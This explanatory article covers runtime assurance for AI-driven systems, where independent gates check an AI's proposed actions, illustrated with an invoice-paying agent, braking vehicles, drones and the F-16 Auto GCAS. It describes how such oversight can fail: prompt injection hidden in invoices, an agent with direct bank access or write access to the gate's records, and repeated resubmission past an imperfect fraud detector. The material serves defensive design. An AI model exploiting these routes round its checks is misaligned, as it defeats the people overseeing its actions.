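# Defence in depth for AI-assisted systems: a primary decision policy with independent invariant checks

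## Why check an AI's decisions against separately written rules?

Defence in depth means placing several layers of protection between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that a single failure does not cause an accident. Some engineers now apply this practice to systems in which an AI decides what to do. Often, one component chooses the actions and a second, written separately, checks each action against a short list of rules before it takes effect. Engineers hope the rules will still prevent harm if the AI is wrong, badly trained or later replaced by a different model.

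A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent is a language model that can act through connected software. It reads invoices, matches them to orders, works out what the company owes and proposes payments. The agent is the system's *primary policy*, the component, often a learned model, that chooses the system's actions.

The company also writes down three conditions: money goes only to bank accounts that a member of staff has confirmed by telephone, the company pays each invoice only once, and the day's payments stay under £50,000. Each is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold at every moment, whatever the primary policy chooses. The *gate* sits between the agent and the bank. It tests each proposed action against the invariants and can block, change or replace it. When the gate refuses an action, the *fallback*, a simpler and well-understood behaviour, takes over.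 Here, the system holds the payment and queues the invoice for an accounts clerk.

The gate keeps only a list of confirmed accounts, a list of invoice numbers already paid and the day's running total of payments, T. Each proposal names an invoice, an account and an amount x. The gate allows the payment if the account is on the confirmed list, the invoice number is not on the paid list, and T + x is less than £50,000. It then adds the invoice number to the paid list and x to T. Suppose the company has paid out £46,200 so far today and the agent proposes paying £5,100 for a new invoice from a confirmed supplier. This would bring the total to £51,300, so the gate sends the invoice to the clerk.

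This calculation does not depend on how the agent arrived at its proposal. If the books satisfy the three conditions in the morning, and the gate allows only payments that keep them satisfied, the books will still satisfy them in the evening, even if a fraudster has hidden instructions to the agent in the text of an invoice.

### Rules that fall well short of "correct"

An invariant describes only a small part of correct behaviour. A full description of how to pay invoices correctly would have to cover whether the goods arrived, whether the price matches the order, which discounts apply, and what to do when the company is in dispute with a supplier. The three invariants cover none of this, so an agent that never pays anybody would satisfy them, as would one that misplaces a decimal point and sends a confirmed supplier £4,000 for a £400 delivery.

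In exchange, the company limits its losses. On the worst day it loses less than £50,000, and the money goes to businesses it knows and can telephone again. Even this protection depends on the gate deciding correctly, and it can make two kinds of error. In a *missed violation*, the gate allows an action that breaks an invariant or causes the harm it was meant to prevent, as when a fraudster has persuaded a member of staff to confirm the wrong account. In a *false alarm*, the gate refuses a safe action, such as a payment to an honest supplier who has changed banks and whom nobody has telephoned yet.

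Checking a decision is far easier than making one if the check doesn't have to establish that the decision is fully correct. The agent has to interpret scanned documents and half-finished email threads, while the gate does two look-ups and an addition. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the same point about AI that produces plans, schedules or program code. They argue that how the AI arrived at a design does not matter if the design passes analysis by tools that engineers have built and verified by conventional means. However, they note that an aerodynamic simulator may be unable to analyse an aeroplane with two different sides, and that no reliable analysis exists for a strategy in a real-world conflict.

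Nuclear plants offer an older example. Their protection systems enforce limits on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow, without following the core in detail. These limits keep the plant within what *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a viability domain, a region of operation in which it stays safe. Some checks are quick only because a person has already done the hard part. A computer can immediately check whether an account is on a confirmed list, but only after someone has confirmed the account by telephone.

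### Trenches, reactors and aircraft

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the military. According to *Defense in Depth*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the French and German armies devised the strategy in the First World War, building a deep system of connected trenches and strong points behind the front line to stop an enemy who broke through. The engineers responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling, and ended in a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the people running it. The US Atomic Energy Commission stated in a 1957 report, quoted in NRC (2016), that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense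 were also breached". The Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied the phrase "defense in depth" to civilian reactors in 1965.

People have used the term loosely ever since, as the NRC's *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges. The most orderly version is in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It sets out five levels, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation. Control and limiting systems catch the deviations that happen anyway. Engineered safety features deal with the accidents that the designers foresaw, accident management deals with the ones they did not, and an emergency response outside the plant protects the public if radioactive material escapes. The agency calls the independence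 of the levels "a key element" and gives a practical reason for having several. If the levels are independent, each component need only be moderately reliable, and engineers can confirm moderate reliability from past experience. A single level would have to be so reliable that there would be hardly any data to prove it.

Aviation has a similar rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) lists principles such as sound construction, backup systems and isolating systems from one another, and says that any one of them alone is seldom adequate. Its replacement, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), retains the requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

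A designer can add a second layer by copying the first, which engineers call redundancy, or by adding something of a different kind, which they call diversity. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* illustrates the difference with a person who must not oversleep. Several plug-in clock radios protect against one faulty radio, and setting some to buzz and the others to different stations protects against a little more. A power cut would still silence them all, but a wind-up clock would ring. Chemical plants have the same problem with duplicated sensors and relief valves. The process-safety consultancy Primatech points out that duplicates lower the chance of failure only to the extent that they avoid failing from a shared cause.

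Backup copies of a system offer less protection when they run the same software, because identical programs contain identical mistakes and can all fail at once. According to Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, written for the NRC in 1994, engineers could usually assume that any shared failure in older analogue equipment would come from a slow process, such as corrosion or wear. Because software doesn't allow that assumption, the NRC requires a plant to have a different means of performing any safety function that a common failure could disable, with documented reasons to think that the same failure is unlikely to affect the alternative.

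For the invoice agent, a copy would be a second instance of the same language model, which would read each invoice again and approve the payment. The gate protects differently because it does not read invoices.

### Safe AI, or safe use of AI

One reason to keep a gate, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, is that testing alone cannot practically show that an agent is good enough to work without one. Catastrophic failures in an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years.

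Conventional software avoids this problem because engineers can examine how it works. If that examination leaves them 95% confident that the system has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate, then n hours of successful testing support a prediction of roughly 10n more, and regulators can extend their trust year by year as experience accumulates. Engineers can't examine a learned component in this way. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the component does well on its examples, and nobody can yet tell from the weights why it should do well on the next case. Engineers can instead use a guard (Bloomfield and Rushby's word for the gate), which checks that a property holds in the circumstance that has actually arisen, so they don't have to show that it holds in every circumstance. The guard can be small and conventional enough for engineers to understand completely.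 The *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can then rest mainly on the guard and hardly at all on the AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that continued improvement in models is not enough, and they explain why with an example from Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the developers of the first system will have encountered all its faults and had the chance to fix them, while the developers of the second will have encountered about 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby think learned systems resemble the second. If so, fixing the faults found in use barely reduces the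 rate of future failures.

From this, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, conclude that the field should pursue "safe use of AI" over "safe AI", and even that "we should stop trying to align AI models" for the sake of safety. The second conclusion goes further than their argument supports. Given the numbers, nobody should rest a claim of extreme reliability on training, but it does not follow that training is wasted, and the paper's own nuclear example suggests otherwise. In that example, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it strays, and a fully assured shutdown system backs up both. The limitation system is useful because shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and it makes them rare. A better invoice agent likewise shortens the clerk's queue. The IAEA also forbids plant designers to use accident management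 as an excuse for deficiencies at earlier levels. Few systems need to be as reliable as an airliner, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some applications need only modest confidence, which properly designed statistical testing may be able to supply.

### From "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything"

How well an outside check works depends on how much of the system is AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range that begins with systems where "AI just does perception", such as self-driving cars, which have a great deal of conventional engineering around their learned parts. Next come systems built for one purpose, such as logistics. Because the purpose is known, engineers can list the possible harms and decide how rare each must be. Further along are systems in which a general-purpose language model performs most of the functions and the rest is little more than a wrapper. At the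 far end, "AI does everything", and a general model receives instructions, presses buttons on a screen and strings actions together to do almost any job that a person does at a computer.

An AI's decisions can be hard to check either because the checker lacks reliable facts or because nobody can write the rule. For a self-driving car, the rule is clear enough (do not hit anyone), and conventional software can test a planned manoeuvre against the physics of braking. But the software has to know where the pedestrians are, and finding them takes learned perception, which may be what has failed. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is much easier to check, because an ordinary navigation system can report its position. For a piece of research or a letter to a customer, the facts may all be available, but nobody can write down in advance what makes the work correct. Bloomfield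 and Rushby expect that checking such work will usually need more AI.

The invoice agent is relatively easy to guard, even though it is built on a general-purpose model, because its purpose is narrow and account numbers and sums of money are exact. It would be much harder to guard if the company also asked it to negotiate with suppliers.

Developers can be tempted to put the protection inside the model, through further training or standing instructions. Bloomfield and Rushby liken this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Internal protections rely on the same perception and world model as the behaviour they are meant to restrain, so a mistake in either affects both the behaviour and the protection. These protections may still help, but nobody can show how much.

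People use the word "guardrails" for both a habit instilled in training and a hard cap on payments, which blurs the distinction between them. The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024), a white paper, criticises the idea as an over-simple view of how to control AI's risks and draws on safety engineering for more specific and detailed strategies, especially for general-purpose AI. In dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026), a digital agency's account of an internal debate, one side defended the term, replying that real guardrails are imperfect too (people climb over them, and motorway barriers corrode) and that the word is already too common to dislodge. Both sides agreed that transparency matters more than the label. That seems right, but telling a finance director that the payment agent "has guardrails" does not explain which conditions hold, which component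 enforces them, or what happens to a refused invoice.

### Two conditions

The argument for a gate depends on two conditions, neither of which holds automatically. The first is that every action must pass through the gate. If the invoice agent also holds a company credit card or the password to the online bank, it can make payments that the £50,000 limit doesn't cover. The gate must also control changes to its own records, because an agent that can add an account to the confirmed list can satisfy the first invariant without anyone making a phone call.

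The second is that the gate must not fail for the same reasons as the policy. Even separately written programs can fail together if both rely on the same mistaken record, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a new account number and a new telephone number, and the agent copies both into the supplier database. A member of staff calls the number in the database, and whoever answers confirms the account. The gate then finds the account on its list and lets the payment through. The call would have protected the company only if the telephone number had come from a source other than the invoice.

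## How does the gate decide, and what happens when it refuses?

When the payment gate refuses an action, the invoice waits and nothing gets worse. In most physical systems, waiting can make things worse. A vehicle, for example, is still moving when the gate refuses an action, so the fallback has to bring it to safety from its current position and speed. The gate should therefore allow only *viable actions*, which keep the invariants true and leave the fallback able to keep them true.

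### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues introduced. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes its three parts. The *advanced controller* is the primary policy, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe. The *baseline controller* is the fallback, which engineers have verified in advance. The *decision module* is the gate.

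No fallback works from every starting point, because even the best brakes need some distance. Engineers therefore verify the baseline controller for a *recoverable region*, a set of states from which it is certain to keep the system safe. If the system is in this region, the baseline controller will keep it there. The gate has to stop the AI from taking it out, so at every time step:

1. The AI proposes an action.
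2. The gate calculates the state that the system would reach by the next check.
3. If that state is in the recoverable region, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the gate discards the action and the baseline controller takes over.

If the system starts in the region, it never leaves. Approved actions keep it inside, and so does the fallback.

The recoverable region is smaller than the set of states that satisfy the invariant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so the invariant still holds, but a crash is already certain. A gate that checked only for collisions would have approved every action up to this point, and refusing the next one would not prevent the crash.

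Engineers still build on this design. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for cars, drones and robots that use large general-purpose models. They propose it because a model's good benchmark results do not establish that the whole machine will stay within its limits.

### Braking for a wall

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall at 10 m/s. The gate runs every 0.1 s, the AI may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 4 m/s². How close can the vehicle get before the gate must take over?

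Once the gate has approved an action, it cannot intervene for another 0.1 s. In the worst case, the AI spends that time accelerating as hard as it can. The vehicle then travels

10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m

and reaches 10.2 m/s. Stopping from speed v with brakes that slow the vehicle at rate b takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the fallback now needs

10.2² / (2 × 4) = 13.0 m.

The gate must therefore take over when the wall is less than about 14.0 m away. For any speed v, interval t between checks, acceleration a and braking rate b, the distance is

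d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b).

This is easy to get wrong. If the gate checked only whether the vehicle would hit the wall before the next check, it would step in about a metre from the wall, and the brakes would slow the vehicle only from 10 m/s to 9.6 m/s before impact. A more careful designer might use the stopping distance from the current speed, 12.5 m, but forget the delay before the next check. That gate would let the AI accelerate when the vehicle was 12.6 m from the wall. By the next check, the vehicle would be 11.6 m away and would need 13.0 m to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 3.4 m/s.

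Checking less often makes the gate more restrictive. It would have to take over at 29 m with one check a second, but could wait until 12.7 m with a hundred.

The gate can also be less restrictive if it uses the action the AI has proposed. If the AI proposes to hold its speed, the vehicle needs 1.0 m plus 12.5 m, so the gate can approve the action at any distance above 13.5 m. Phan and colleagues describe both approaches. A designer can shrink the recoverable region by the most the state could change in one step, or the gate can simulate the proposed action. If the system's motion is partly unpredictable, the gate can calculate every state the system might reach by the next check and refuse the action if any is unrecoverable. All these methods depend on correct figures for the vehicle, including its braking rate, which a wet road would reduce.

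*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, verifies Simplex gates that run at intervals, using a theorem prover (software that checks each step of a mathematical proof). The proof has three main conditions. The system must start in a safe state. Whatever the AI does between two checks, the system must stay safe and end the interval either with the AI still allowed to continue or in a state that the fallback can handle. From any such state, the fallback must keep the system safe for as long as it runs.

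In one of their examples, two drones approach each other head-on, as they might between tall buildings, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. The gate must act while the gap between them is still greater than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)),

where D is the required separation, V is the drones' top speed, A is the sideways acceleration and τ is the time between checks. The square root is the time it takes to move a distance D sideways, and 2V is the fastest that the gap can close. If the drones can fly at 15 m/s, the required separation is 20 m, the sideways acceleration is 2.5 m/s² and the gate runs every half second, the drone has to start moving aside when the other is still 155 m away. In another example, in which one drone follows another, the attempt to write the proof revealed a limit on τ that the designers had to add before they could show that the system was safe.

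### Filtering: the smallest change that is safe

A Simplex gate has only two settings, so the AI can accelerate at 14.1 m but the vehicle brakes as hard as it can at 13.9 m. Hobbs and colleagues note that this switching can wear out machinery and make the ride unpleasant. A filter instead changes the AI's action by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

To build one, engineers need a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the vehicle, they can use

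h = 8d − v²,

where d is the distance to the wall. This is positive whenever the brakes can stop the vehicle in time (the 8 is twice the braking rate). The filter then limits how fast h can fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that the designer chooses, which is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Far from the edge, h can fall quickly. At the edge it cannot fall at all, so the system cannot cross. If some permitted action always satisfies this condition, h is a *control barrier function*. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

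choose the u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to the condition on h,

where u_AI is the action that the AI proposed.

When the vehicle accelerates at u, h changes at a rate of −2v(4 + u). If the designer chooses α(h) = h and the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.4d − 9.

At 30 m the limit is 3 m/s², so the filter does not restrict the AI's acceleration. It begins to do so at 27.5 m. At 20 m the vehicle must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 12.5 m it must brake at the full 4 m/s². If the designer makes α five times as large, the filter does nothing until 15.5 m, but then goes from no restriction to requiring full braking within 3 m. These figures assume that the filter corrects the action continuously, so a filter that runs every 0.1 s needs some extra margin.

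Full braking always satisfies the condition in this example, so the filter always has a solution. Other choices of h fail, such as the distance to the wall. The rate of change of h would then be −v, which does not include u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. This happens because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. Researchers have developed more elaborate barrier functions for such cases. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main difficulty in practice is finding a large region in which a safe action always exists.

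### Shielding: removing unsafe actions in advance

A shield does most of its computation before the system runs. It needs a finite model, which lists the situations the system can be in, the actions available and everything that might happen next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) turns this model into a game. The environment chooses what happens, the system chooses how to respond, and the system loses if it ever breaks the safety rule.

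An algorithm works out the winning region W, which contains every situation from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the situations that satisfy the rule and removes those from which the environment could force the system out. This may leave other situations without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats the process until there is nothing left to remove. The shield then allows these actions:

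{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where g is the current situation, l is the latest observation and δ gives the situation that follows if the system takes action a.

Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To reduce wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The resulting shield does not let the controller open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of the fastest inflow could fill the tank before the valve could close again. The algorithm derived this limit from the four conditions in the specification and a game with 602 states.

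The shield can give the AI a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. The second arrangement works even with a finished policy that can't receive a list. The AI can also rank its preferred actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

The finite model limits where engineers can use shields. To shield the vehicle, they might divide its distance from the wall into 1,000 bands and its speed into 200, which gives 200,000 situations. Adding a second vehicle with the same number of bands would give 40 billion. Alshiekh and colleagues reply that the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the safety rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model automatically for small grid worlds, such as one with a slippery path beside lava, and computes the shield once before training starts.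 Generating a model is much easier for a simulated world, whose rules are already in a program, than for a road.

If the environment does something that the model rules out, the shield's guarantee no longer applies. The algorithm counts this as a win for the system, so the shield may then allow any action.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking a whole recovery plan

Ordinary Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have verified for every state the AI might reach. That is fairly simple for braking in a straight line, but it may not be possible for a group of aircraft flying near one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) avoid the problem in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* by checking each recovery plan while the system is running, instead of verifying the fallback in advance.

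The gate always keeps one safe plan in storage. At each step:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The fallback proposes a complete plan that begins with this action and ends with the system safe.
3. The gate simulates the plan. If it is safe all the way through and remains safe afterwards, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise, the gate keeps the old one.
4. The system carries out the first action in the stored plan and removes it from the plan, unless it is the last, which the system repeats.

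Suppose the vehicle is 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the AI proposes to accelerate. The plan is to accelerate for 0.1 s, then brake to a stop and stay there. This takes 14.0 m, so the gate accepts it. At the next check the vehicle is 13.99 m from the wall and moving at 10.2 m/s, and the AI proposes to accelerate again. The new plan would take about 14.6 m, so the gate rejects it and continues with the stored plan, whose next action is to brake. The vehicle stops about a metre from the wall.

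This is safe even if the AI and the fallback are both wrong, because the gate only replaces a safe plan with another that it has checked. A faulty fallback might propose driving through the wall, but the gate would reject that plan and keep the old one. The gate also keeps the old plan if the simulation takes too long. The fallback can therefore be an unverified neural network.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method in simulations of F-16s crossing a circle, with a neural-network collision-avoidance system as the fallback. That system was designed for encounters between two aircraft. Used alone with three, it let two of them come within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Adding a gate that required 1,500 feet of separation kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the fallback alone was safe but overcautious, keeping them at least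 5,342 feet apart, while the gate let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely with the gate, never coming closer than 1,500.5 feet.

The method leaves little margin unless the designer adds some, as the extra half foot shows. In these flights, the gate predicted the aircraft's movements with the simulation's own model, so its predictions were unlikely to be wrong. Real aircraft would need a larger separation or a gate that considers a range of possible movements. Mehmood and colleagues tested that kind of gate with seven simulated robots. Allowing for errors in the robots' sensors or movements took only about 2 milliseconds per check, but the robots' motion is much simpler than an aircraft's.

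The system also needs a safe plan before it starts. For the F-16s, the plan was to fly in circles indefinitely. A later version of the work, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, adds that the method is a poor choice if the gate often runs out of time, because the system then spends too long following old plans.

| Design | Test at each step | What engineers must supply | If the action fails the test |
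|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Is the next state in the recoverable region? | A model of the system's motion and a fallback verified for the whole region | The fallback takes over |
| Filter | Does h fall no faster than α(h) allows? | Equations of motion and a region in which a safe action always exists | The filter substitutes the closest safe action |
| Shield | Does the action lead to a situation in W? | A finite model of everything the environment might do | The shield removes or replaces the action |
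| Black-Box Simplex | Is the whole recovery plan safe? | An accurate model, a fast simulation and one safe plan to start with | The system continues with the stored plan |

Ordinary Simplex seems the best choice for a machine that can simply stop, since its fallback is easy to verify and its rule fits on one line. The other designs are worth the extra work when abrupt switching causes problems, when the rule involves a sequence of events (as with the water valve), or when nobody can verify a fallback.

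All four need information about the system's current state and how it moves. Where learned perception supplies that state, Zheng and colleagues recommend that the software report the uncertainty of its estimates and flag anything it does not recognise, so that the gate does not treat uncertain estimates as fact.

### Giving control back to the AI

The gate also needs a rule for when the fallback should stop. In the original Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the AI stayed disabled until a person switched it back on. This is reasonable for a system that rarely fails and has an operator nearby, but for a delivery robot, a single refused action would end the trip.

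The opposite approach is to return control as soon as the AI proposes an acceptable action. In the braking example, after 0.1 s of braking from 10.2 m/s, the vehicle is 12.99 m from the wall and moving at 9.8 m/s. If the AI proposes to hold this speed, the vehicle will need 12.985 m to stop, so the gate approves. At the next check, the vehicle has to brake again. It remains safe, but it approaches the wall jerkily because control keeps switching between the AI and the fallback.

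Neural Simplex, the design by Phan and colleagues, avoids this by setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and must stay 0.2 m from obstacles. When the rover is at top speed, the fallback takes over if the AI's next action would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle, and the AI regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. For other systems, the gate simulates what the AI would do over the next several steps and returns control only if those steps would not trigger the fallback again.

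The AI can also learn from the refusal. While the fallback is driving, the Neural Simplex system continues to query the AI for its proposed action, simulates the result and trains the AI to avoid unrecoverable actions. The fallback took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 trips. Phan and colleagues then tested the AI without the gate on 1,000 trips. The extra training reduced the number of trips in which it proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and increased the number in which it reached its target from 865 to 970. The gate would still have been necessary for those 8, and it has to keep working as the AI changes.

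An AI can become dependent on the gate if the gate corrects its mistakes during training without penalising them. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum. When a controller proposed an unrecoverable action, one method replaced it with the fallback's action and trained the controller on that. The other penalised the controller for its own action. Without the gate, controllers trained by the first method proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests, while those trained by the second never did. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise warn that their shield may have to stay in place after training.

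Some fallbacks can prevent further harm but not undo what the AI has already done. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback turns off the pump, because no controller can remove insulin from the body. The gate must therefore refuse a dose that would cause dangerously low blood sugar later, even if the patient's blood sugar is normal now. In simulations with a deliberately undertrained AI, the gate intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs. The AI learned from these, and the gate did not intervene in any of the remaining 9,600.

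A machine with several invariants may also need several fallbacks, and these can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One experimental system deals with the most serious danger first, as a pilot would, so it may pull up and cross the boundary. A single system that considers both dangers together might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but such a system costs more and takes longer to develop.

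### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a gate of this kind on its F-16 fighters since late 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects against crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, reports on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Here the primary policy is a human pilot, but the gate works as it would for an AI.

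The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares this with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control when the aircraft is clear of the terrain. This is a Simplex design in which the gate simulates the fallback. The developers chose a single fixed manoeuvre because they could verify it in advance and because pilots already knew it from training.

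In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the difference may just mean one is older. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports 12 F-16s, and adds three F-22s. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type. The saves are good evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but calculating its failure rate would also require the number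 of crashes it should have prevented and did not.

Other air forces and services are adopting the idea. The US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on December 2, 2026 that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that will take control of an F-16 about to crash, even if the pilot is unconscious.

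### Keeping the pilots from switching it off

Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and they can turn Auto GCAS off. During its development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. A false alarm could therefore leave them without its protection for the rest of the flight, or for good. The developers ranked their requirements accordingly: first do no harm, then do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. Although this order looks strange for a collision-avoidance system, Hobbs and colleagues say it was critical to the system's acceptance.

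To avoid interfering, the system has to wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study, the developers asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and to pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. For each run, they calculated how much later a recovery could have started and still just cleared the ground. From the results, they settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than this remaining, the developers do not count it as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would have acted sooner. The system therefore has about a second and a half in which to act before the fallback would fail.

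This intervention comes much later than a cautious designer might choose, and it leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft's position. Pilots can adjust the margin. The normal setting leaves enough for most flying, and a second setting reduces it for very low flight, which gives less protection.

The developers also listed situations in which the system must not act. It stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow to perform the manoeuvre, and when a component it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation sensor, for example, might cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

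Other machines need a different balance. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which should almost never close on a person but can reopen unnecessarily quite often, since passengers can usually take the stairs.

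## Does the guarantee survive when the AI is retrained or replaced?

A company that buys an invoice agent this year will probably run it on a different language model next year. If every update meant repeating the safety analysis, the company would soon give up either the updates or the analysis. With a gate, the company should be able to change the AI without repeating the analysis, because the safety argument concerns the gate and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the primary controller, and that the verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. They add that a gate should increase confidence in a system but does not replace having some confidence in the controller itself.

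*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out exactly when the argument carries over, which nobody had done until recently. It begins with a common kind of gate that does not meet these conditions.

### Fifty tries at a 5% test

The payment gate's look-ups are exact, so checking again whether an account is on the confirmed list gives the same answer. But many gates have to estimate. Suppose the company adds a learned fraud detector that scores each proposed payment and wrongly passes 5% of the fraudulent ones.

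That sounds like a 5% risk, and it would be if the agent made one proposal and stopped. But agents usually respond to a refusal by trying something else. If all k of the agent's proposals are unsafe, the detector's errors are independent, and the first proposal to pass goes ahead, the chance that an unsafe one gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^k,

where α is the error rate on a single proposal. With α = 0.05, this is 0.40 for ten proposals and 0.92 for fifty. The agent need not be hostile. It only has to keep trying, or to generate many candidates and choose its favourite from those that pass.

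The detector's errors may not be independent. If the agent resubmits the same payment and the detector always gives the same answer, the risk stays at 5% however often the agent tries. The risk is highest when the agent submits variants of the payment and the detector never wrongly approves more than one of them. The chance that one gets through is then min(1, kα), where k is the number of proposals and α is the 5% error rate, which gives 50% for ten proposals and 100% for twenty. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to plan for this worst case.

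### Approving a whole set at once

Wan and colleagues solve the problem by changing what the gate has to get right. Before it considers any proposal, the gate works out the complete set of actions that it is willing to approve. Call this set A, and let V(x) be the set of actions that really are viable when the system is in state x. The requirement is

P(A contains an action outside V(x)) ≤ α.

Wan and colleagues call this setwise soundness. The error rate now applies to the whole set, so the AI gains nothing by trying every action in it.

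In the braking example, suppose the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s and its sensor measures the wall as 13.9 m away, give or take 0.3 m. The gate uses the shortest distance, 13.6 m, and approves any acceleration up to about 0.39 m/s². If the true distance is within the sensor's range, all of those accelerations are viable. If the sensor is wrong by more than 0.3 m 5% of the time, the chance that the approved set contains a bad action is at most 5%, whether the AI makes one proposal or fifty. Shields and barrier-function filters already compute sets like this, so they meet the requirement as long as they have the system's true state and their model is correct.

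The paper's first theorem has two parts. One is that, for a single decision, the highest chance of carrying out an unviable proposal, across all possible AIs, equals the chance that A contains an unviable action. The gate carries out only proposals in A, so an unviable one can get through only if A contains one. To show that this worst case can occur, Wan and colleagues imagine an AI that knows the true state of the system, sees A, and picks an unviable action whenever there is one. No real AI is that well informed, but a guarantee that holds against this one also covers retries, updates and deliberate sabotage. A gate that doesn't meet the requirement can't offer such a guarantee.

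The other part adds up the risk over T decisions:

P(an invariant is ever broken) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

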